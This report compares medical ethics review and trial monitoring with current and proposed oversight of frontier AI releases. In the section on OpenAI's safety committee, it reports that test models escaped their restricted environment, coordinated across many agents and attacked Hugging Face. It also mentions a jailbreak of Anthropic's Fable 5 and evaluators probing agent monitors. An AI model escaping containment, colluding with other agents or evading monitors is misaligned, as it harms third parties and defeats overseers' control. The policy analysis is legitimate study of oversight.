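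Even visible harm can be hard to blame on a board. Between 2004 and 2009, the SUPPORT trial compared two oxygen levels for premature babies, both within the range that American paediatricians accepted. More babies died at the lower level. Federal officials faulted the lead university's board for approving consent forms that left out this risk, as GAO recounts in *Institutional review boards*. But rejecting the trial might not have saved any babies, since doctors could have used the same oxygen levels outside it.

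Comparing places with and without boards would help show whether review prevents harm, but rich countries require approval for nearly all medical research on people. Poorer countries once offered a better comparison. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, noted that many low-income countries had no law requiring review, or had one that was incomplete or poorly enforced. They also warned against comparing injuries before and after a country sets up boards. If the country's hospitals start running trials for more serious diseases at the same time, injuries could rise even if the boards are effective.

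Official records don't show whether ethics review prevents harm, because inspectors mainly check whether boards follow procedure, not whether they make good decisions. The FDA found nothing serious enough for regulatory action in 96% of its board inspections from 2010 to 2021. The most common faults in its warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies considered creating a central database of adverse events, meaning any medical problems participants suffer during a study. Officials thought it could help them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data would support general conclusions. The objection is reasonable, because a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires.

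### What researchers have studied instead

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published the first systematic review of research on American ethics boards. They found 43 studies, mostly about how boards were organised, how long they took to review proposals and how often they disagreed. None established how well boards protected participants, and Abbott and Grady called for data on the risks that participants actually experience.

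A larger international review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), found the same gap. Nicholls and colleagues screened more than 4,000 titles and abstracts and kept 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014. Three-quarters examined administrative processes, while only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a way that others could measure. The review found no controlled trial of any ethics review procedure.

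Their search ended in March 2014, but GAO still found no validated measure of protection in 2023. David Resnik argued in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) that more studies of staffing, speed and consistency will not provide such a measure unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights.

When AEREO researchers asked board directors to name the core elements of quality, they mentioned staff qualifications, compliance and facilitating research, but not participant protection, according to Relias Media. The directors may have thought protection too obvious to mention, but a board that never defines its main purpose is unlikely to measure whether it achieves it.

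### Do boards' changes help participants?

Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 board panels at 10 large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce that risk. An issue that went undiscussed at a meeting wasn't necessarily neglected, because a reviewer may have settled it with the investigator beforehand.

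Review boards can make consent forms worse by changing them. William Burman and colleagues (2003) followed the consent forms for two tuberculosis trials through local review at 25 sites. Boards made a median of about 46 changes to each form, roughly 85% of which altered the wording without affecting the meaning. The approved forms were longer and harder to read than the originals, and about two-thirds contained at least one error in describing the trial or in a required section.

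Better forms might not help much either. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel (2004) reviewed experiments on ways to improve participants' understanding. Improved forms raised understanding significantly in only 6 of 15 trials, and most of those six had weak methods. Longer conversations with a member of staff raised it significantly in three of five trials, and the other two showed improvements that were not significant. A board may therefore improve understanding more by asking who will explain the study, and for how long, than by editing the form again.

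There is even less evidence on physical safety. The panels Lidz studied often asked for changes to study design, and some of those changes may have prevented injuries. Testing this would require comparing injuries under the original and revised plans, but researchers carry out only the revised plan.

### What AEREO would measure

AEREO wants boards to study what happens to participants after approval. In AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency*, the group points out that the speed of a review reveals nothing about whether it protects anyone. AEREO's *Recommendations* asks boards to give priority to three things:

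- how good the consent process is and whether participants understand the study
- whether adverse events could have been avoided
- what taking part was like for participants

Luke Gelinas, a senior board chair at the commercial firm Advarra, sees a problem with judging boards by participants' experiences. At a federal webinar summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), he argued that people can be harmed even after an excellent review, or unharmed after a terrible one. A participant who had a bad consent conversation may also not know whether to blame the board's form or the doctor who explained it. Gelinas would instead judge a board by whether its decision was justified, given the information it had.

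That is a fairer way to grade a board, but it cannot show whether good decisions make participants safer. Reviewers could come closer to showing this by judging whether each serious injury was avoidable, meaning that a careful board could have foreseen it from the protocol. They would need to guard against hindsight, for example by mixing in protocols of trials that went well and hiding the outcomes.

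The federal effort to choose measures has slowed. An advisory committee to the health department approved recommendations on the subject in October 2023. Its subcommittee had suggested measures such as turnaround times, error rates and accreditation status, according to JD Supra. Most of these again describe process. The committee was terminated in March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. In July the department dismissed Molly Klote, the director of OHRP, after six months in the job. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new employee to study parts of the revised Common Rule. GAO lists its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as only partially addressed, and the latest progress it records is from June 2024.

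### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene into an artery leading to his liver. The trial tested safety, and nobody expected it to cure him. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

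The university's ethics board and the FDA had approved the trial, and an NIH advisory committee had debated it in public in 1995. Reviewers knew that the virus could inflame the liver and that the volunteers were unlikely to benefit. The university knew that James Wilson, who directed the institute behind the trial, had founded a company that helped fund the institute. An early version of the consent form mentioned that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The version Gelsinger signed left this out, and a board could have insisted on restoring it.

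Other failures were not visible to the board. The US Justice Department alleged that earlier participants had suffered toxic effects that should have ended the trial, and that reports to the FDA, NIH and the ethics board had misrepresented them. The university paid $517,496 in 2005 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The FDA also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for the protocol when he received the infusion. A committee that reviews documents could not have caught that. It also could not easily have predicted his reaction, since another volunteer had tolerated a similar dose.

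After his death, NIH asked other researchers using this type of virus to report past problems. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events. NIH required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39 of them. In March 2000 the FDA and NIH announced that sponsors of gene therapy trials would have to submit monitoring plans. The main remedy was closer supervision of trials after approval.

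### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Two other men received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, the bodies of the six men given the antibody began releasing massive amounts of cytokines, the chemicals that immune cells use to signal to each other. All six developed organ failure and needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

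A local ethics committee and the British medicines regulator had both approved the TGN1412 trial. The regulator's investigation found no contamination or dosing mistake, so the harm came from following the approved plan. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated, which looked like a wide safety margin. The committee could not have known that this margin was misleading, because only later laboratory work showed that the monkeys' equivalent immune cells lacked the molecule that the drug activates in humans.

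But the committee could have known that the drug was new to humans and stimulated the immune system directly, and that staff would dose the men about ten minutes apart. A member with no training in pharmacology could have asked why staff would not wait to see how the first man reacted. Waiting a day would probably have spared the other five men, though it would not have helped the first.

Judging the starting dose required specialist knowledge. An expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff reported in December 2006 that the dose would have occupied about 90% of the drug's targets in the body, far too many for a first test. The group advised basing first doses on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, leaving time between dosing the first volunteers, and having regulators consult outside experts about high-risk drugs. European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007.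 As in Gelsinger's case, most of the new work went to sponsors and regulators.

Neither case shows how often boards fail, since any board that stopped an equally dangerous trial left no victims for a government to investigate.

### Deterrence or other safeguards?

Boards may do most of their good before they receive an application. Coleman and Bouësseau argue that having to ask permission should by itself weed out the worst misconduct. Researchers must write a protocol and document consent, which makes it harder to enrol people without asking them. For example, a doctor who wanted to inject patients with cancer cells without telling them would now have to describe that plan in writing to a committee.

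This is plausible, and experiments like those Beecher exposed seem to have become rarer in American medicine. But boards arrived along with other changes. A 1962 law had already made consent a general requirement in trials of new drugs, Tuskegee made abuse a national scandal, and patients became more willing to sue. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of any decline was due to the boards.

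Alternatively, other safeguards may prevent most of the harm. At the webinar, Nichelle Cobb of the accreditation body AAHRPP called ethics boards necessary but not sufficient, because participants also depend on scientific review, safety committees and, above all, the research team. In a company's heart-drug trial, for example, FDA specialists examine the animal data, a monitoring board may track deaths, and the company fears lawsuits. Without an ethics board, the trial would lose some protection but would still have several outside checks.

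For company drug trials, the second reading fits the record better, since detecting the failures behind Gelsinger's death and the TGN1412 injuries mostly required specialist knowledge or information from inside the trial. Deterrence probably matters more in university research without a drug or device, such as a psychology experiment that deceives its volunteers, because the board may be the only outsider who sees the plan. But the potential injuries in such research are usually smaller, so even a strong deterrent effect might prevent little physical harm.

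### A study that could separate them

An experiment could measure the deterrent effect of ethics review by using a lottery to assign projects to different types of review as soon as they win funding. Sending finished protocols to different boards would miss this effect, because researchers have already written them to pass. Half the researchers would expect a full board review, and half would expect a short check by one trained reviewer. A second lottery would give half of each group extra independent monitoring once the study began. The experiment would include only low- and moderate-risk research, and a safety panel could stop any project. Federal agencies would have to waive some of their usual rules.

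| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| First drafts by researchers expecting a full review or a short check | Deterrence |
| First drafts and approved versions of the same protocols | The board's corrections |
| Participants' understanding and avoidable injuries after full review or a short check | The total benefit of full review |
| The same outcomes with and without extra monitoring | The benefit of a later safeguard |

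Experts would rate the drafts without knowing which group they came from. If full review reduced injuries only in studies without extra monitoring, that would suggest monitoring can substitute for full review in preventing injuries. The experiment would still understate deterrence, because researchers who have dealt with boards for years would keep their habits even when the lottery exempted them from review.

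Injuries would be the hardest outcome to measure. If full review cut avoidable serious injuries from 3 to 2 per 1,000 participants, the experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Participants' understanding would be much easier to measure, because about 350 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who passed a comprehension test. Both groups would need to be larger if results varied widely between studies.

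Riskier research needs a different approach, because no American agency should exempt dangerous trials from review for the sake of an experiment. A country just introducing boards could choose by lottery which hospitals get them first. Researchers could then compare hospitals with and without boards in the same months, so they would be less likely than in a before-and-after comparison to mistake other changes over time for the boards' effects. No hospital would lose existing protection, and all would have boards by the end of the rollout.

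## Who can block a frontier AI release today?

An AI company in the United States doesn't need anyone else's approval to release a frontier model. A committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit parent has the power closest to an ethics review board's veto. The US government imposed the most forceful stop so far when it used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026.

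| Body | Who appoints it? | What does it see? | Can it stop a release? | Who can override it? | Known stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Company briefings on safety tests | Yes | The company cannot, but the nonprofit's board could change its powers | At least two formal requests for delay |
| OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board | The two companies | Models awaiting deployment | It was supposed to approve them first | Unclear | None publicly known |
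| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Little public detail | Only indirectly, through the directors it elects | A large majority of shareholders can change its rules | None publicly known |
| Evaluators working inside companies | The company that invites them | Whatever the access agreement covers | No | The company can ignore them | None publicly known |
| US government | Elected and appointed officials | Models that companies choose to share | Yes, through export controls | Courts or Congress | Anthropic's models, for nineteen days |

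### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up this committee to make recommendations, then turned it into a board oversight committee in September 2024 under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it held this power "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether it could act alone. In *OpenAI founds independent body*, heise online questioned how the committee could be independent when all four members also sat on OpenAI's board.

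The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit, and they agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

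- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- It can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.

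The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

On paper, this is close to a binding veto. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement by itself, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco. But the nonprofit can change the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent, as long as it gives advance notice. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so the committee was checking most of the people who could weaken it.

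In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. Outsiders can't tell whether it held up a dangerous model or asked for a few more days of testing.

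OpenAI's staff can also delay a release by raising concerns. In September 2026 the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

A veto over releases does little to prevent damage that a model causes before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched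 it and resumed testing three days later.

The committee could have intervened, because its authority covers model development as well as release. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff. Ethics review boards have a similar problem when they can suspend a trial but see only scattered reports of individual deaths.

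The committee remained part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in 2026. Its main change was a new member, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He joined in September while also working at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. He can observe the company's board but not vote, which satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the company's board.

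Christiano has been willing to criticize OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters to the committee because it relies on the company's employees for its evidence.

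### Two older bodies

OpenAI and Microsoft created the Deployment Safety Board to review models before the companies deployed them. Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. In testimony about the board in *Musk v. Altman*, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell said that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

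In a second account, reported by AI Directory, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her that a new model did not need a safety board review. Both accounts come from former insiders. If they are right, people could bypass the board by not submitting a model to it. An investigator who skips ethics review risks losing federal funding or having the FDA ignore the trial's data, but Microsoft faced no comparable penalty.

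Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence releases indirectly, through the company's board. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. They could therefore replace directors who approved reckless releases, but that is a slow way to stop one model. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

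### What companies put in writing

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

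They found independent oversight "largely absent". The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own auditors check whether staff follow its rules. The frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

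The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good habits and a vague document would score poorly. For example, as of September 2026, OpenAI's framework did not mention the safety committee's power to halt releases, which OpenAI had confirmed to two states, because the company had not updated the document since April 2025. Still, companies could improve quickly on governance. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%.

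### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models through the same kind of access that customers have. Such tests reveal little about how a company monitors models it is still training or uses only internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with an employee's access.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first trial of this arrangement took place in March 2026. One person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave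 much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI also published principles for its assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

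OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

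The assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to say. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

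Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

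Apollo can at least describe the conditions and limits of its work publicly. OpenAI agreed to this, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The monitoring board in the LIGHT trial had no such freedom when the sponsor published misleading results.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Trust, and eventually to the government. The evaluators would supply information for someone else's decision, much as a monitoring board's warning can give an ethics review board grounds to suspend a trial.

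### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can achieve a lot without a veto. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

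A company's outside evaluator had publicly corrected it, and NPR reports that the findings led to calls for new regulation. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, so it is unclear how much METR's work influenced the decision. METR had no power to order the company to slow down.

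Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help a less careful company. But with the redactions, readers have to take METR's word for its main estimate, and another company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers be allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that evaluators state whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

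### What the US government can do

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for reviewing frontier models. Companies would voluntarily give the government access for up to thirty days before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. She could not establish what starts the thirty-day period, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends.

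A voluntary request can still be hard to refuse. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI restricted access for two weeks. De Mooy suspects that companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. If so, the government's position resembles that of a monitoring board, which can only advise the sponsor but whose advice is risky to ignore.

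Export controls are binding. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had played no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed.

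Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order, and he asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after a falling-out with the Department of War. There is no proof of that, but without published criteria, a company cannot show that it was treated unfairly, and officials cannot easily rebut the accusation. Customers also discovered that the government could switch off, without warning, a model they depended on.

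On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, promising independent audits and strong internal controls. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the arrangement self-regulation. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

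### Binding rules

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law doesn't require anyone to approve a model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

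A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. The older framework provides for work with outside evaluators, but under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". Illinois's SB 315 leaves companies less discretion over checks by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to verify compliance.

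The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies that sign its code of practice for the most capable models must use qualified independent evaluators and submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission can act on evidence of danger, as with an order to suspend a trial, but a company does not need its approval before each release.

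### Who would have to prove what?

Apart from academic designs for new review boards, the main American proposals differ on whether a company must show that its model is safe or someone else must show that it is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on government-licensed private auditors. An auditor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the related draft Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. He also worries that auditors who depend on AI companies for fees could become rubber stamps, a concern experts also raised about commercial ethics boards.

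A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would be a useful check on an unexplained order like the one against Fable 5. But to block a model before release, the government would have to prove imminent danger when nobody outside the company had used the model and the company held most of the evidence.

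Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

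| Proposal | Who must show what? | What happens otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor must find an imminent catastrophic risk before the Secretary of Commerce steps in | The model can come out |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | The model can come out |
| De Mooy's standards for federal review | The government must cite a legal power to restrict a model after a fixed deadline | The model can come out |
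| Amodei's outline | The company must assess its risks and undergo outside testing | The government can block risky training |
| Sexton's mandatory vetting | An independent evaluation must find that the model is safe to release | The model stays unreleased |

Sexton's plan is the closest to ethics review, because a company could not release a model without clearance. This would delay releases, and he concedes that frontier models come out every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. He also accepts that giving the decision to an executive agency could increase political interference.

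David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only large companies can afford. The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic has drafted a bill that would govern its own products. But the objection is a better argument against letting AI companies write the rules than against outside testing, and Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs.

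## Would a medical-style review board work for frontier AI?

Governments or companies could fairly easily give an AI board the powers of a medical one, but it would be much harder to give it evidence of the same quality. A monitoring board compares deaths in two similar groups of patients, and nobody can run that comparison for a model that might one day help someone build a weapon.

Medicine divides the review of research between two boards, and proposals for AI are easier to judge if divided the same way. Under prior approval, a company would need a board's agreement before beginning a large training run or releasing a model, just as investigators need an ethics review board to approve their protocol before they enrol patients. Under monitoring, a board would follow the model through training, internal use and gradual release to customers, much as a data safety monitoring board follows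 a trial. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal tests, which is an argument for monitoring.

### Who draws on medicine?

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that a company's ethics board could act as an institutional review board for new models, responsible for safety in general and not only for the people in a study. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market would suit AI. The FDA is a regulator, but its veto works much like an ethics board's. *Certified Safe* (2024) also draws on the FDA, though most of its procedure comes from the way the US government certifies new aircraft.

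Other proposals include similar powers but model them on fields other than medicine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and car factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on financial auditing and product testing, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mainly on bank supervision.

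### Designs for prior approval

Schuett and colleagues think a board's power depends largely on whether it is inside or outside the company. An internal board gets information more easily, but managers can disband it and don't have to follow its decisions. An external board can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions binding. If the company ignored them anyway, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

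Earlier corporate boards give some reason for pessimism. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at the taser maker Axon resigned after the company announced, without consulting the board, plans for taser-carrying drones in schools. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models.

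They expected many companies to refuse a board with that much power. OpenAI has since accepted something close to it, but as a condition of its restructuring. In the twelve company safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, chief executives mostly kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

Carpenter and Ezell explain why a regulator's veto works better when combined with compulsory testing. A drug company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would, because the results determine whether it can sell the drug. It also has other drugs in development, so it wants to keep the regulator's trust. An AI company that releases several models a year would want to keep that trust for the same reason.

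The FDA can do this partly because a drug is a particular molecule with an easily identified maker, and doctors know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. Customers can change an AI model after approval by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, and a developer might train one secretly or in another country. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle to regulating AI this way.

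Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for frontier AI. Under the law of 1906, the FDA had no veto over ordinary drugs and could act only once they were on sale. It gained the power to review them before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with limited powers and learn. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators may learn from a mistake that society cannot easily recover from.

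The more detailed plan in *Certified Safe* would require a company to get a federal agency's permission before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The company would have to predict what the model would be able to do at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. If a test at one of those points gave a result outside the margin, the company would have to revise its predictions for later points. The agency's board could force a pause, for example if a model a third of the way through training matched the best existing ones and seemed likely to improve much further.

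The predictions are the best part of this plan. A company that has written down what it expects cannot easily explain away a surprise, and a surprise is a reason for caution even if nobody yet knows what it means. The weakest part comes after training, when the company must show that the model meets a list of safety requirements. Nobody has written an adequate list, and *Certified Safe* itself warns that very specific requirements can miss a danger while giving an illusion of safety, and that vague ones are hard to test.

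### Designs for monitoring

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors who examine a company's security, its decisions and the models it uses internally, as well as the products it sells. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

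An audit's findings would expire once the model or its surroundings changed enough to make them unreliable. Software would monitor for changes between full reviews, and a new release or serious incident would trigger another review. Like a monitoring board, these auditors would see confidential information but have no veto. However, they would publish conclusions for outsiders to use, whereas a monitoring board usually stays silent until the trial ends.

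Hastings-Woodhouse gives the people closest to the model much more power. In her plan for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches humans at every mental task, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and if their case seemed credible, it would reach the project's board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would also have to vote before training began, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems.

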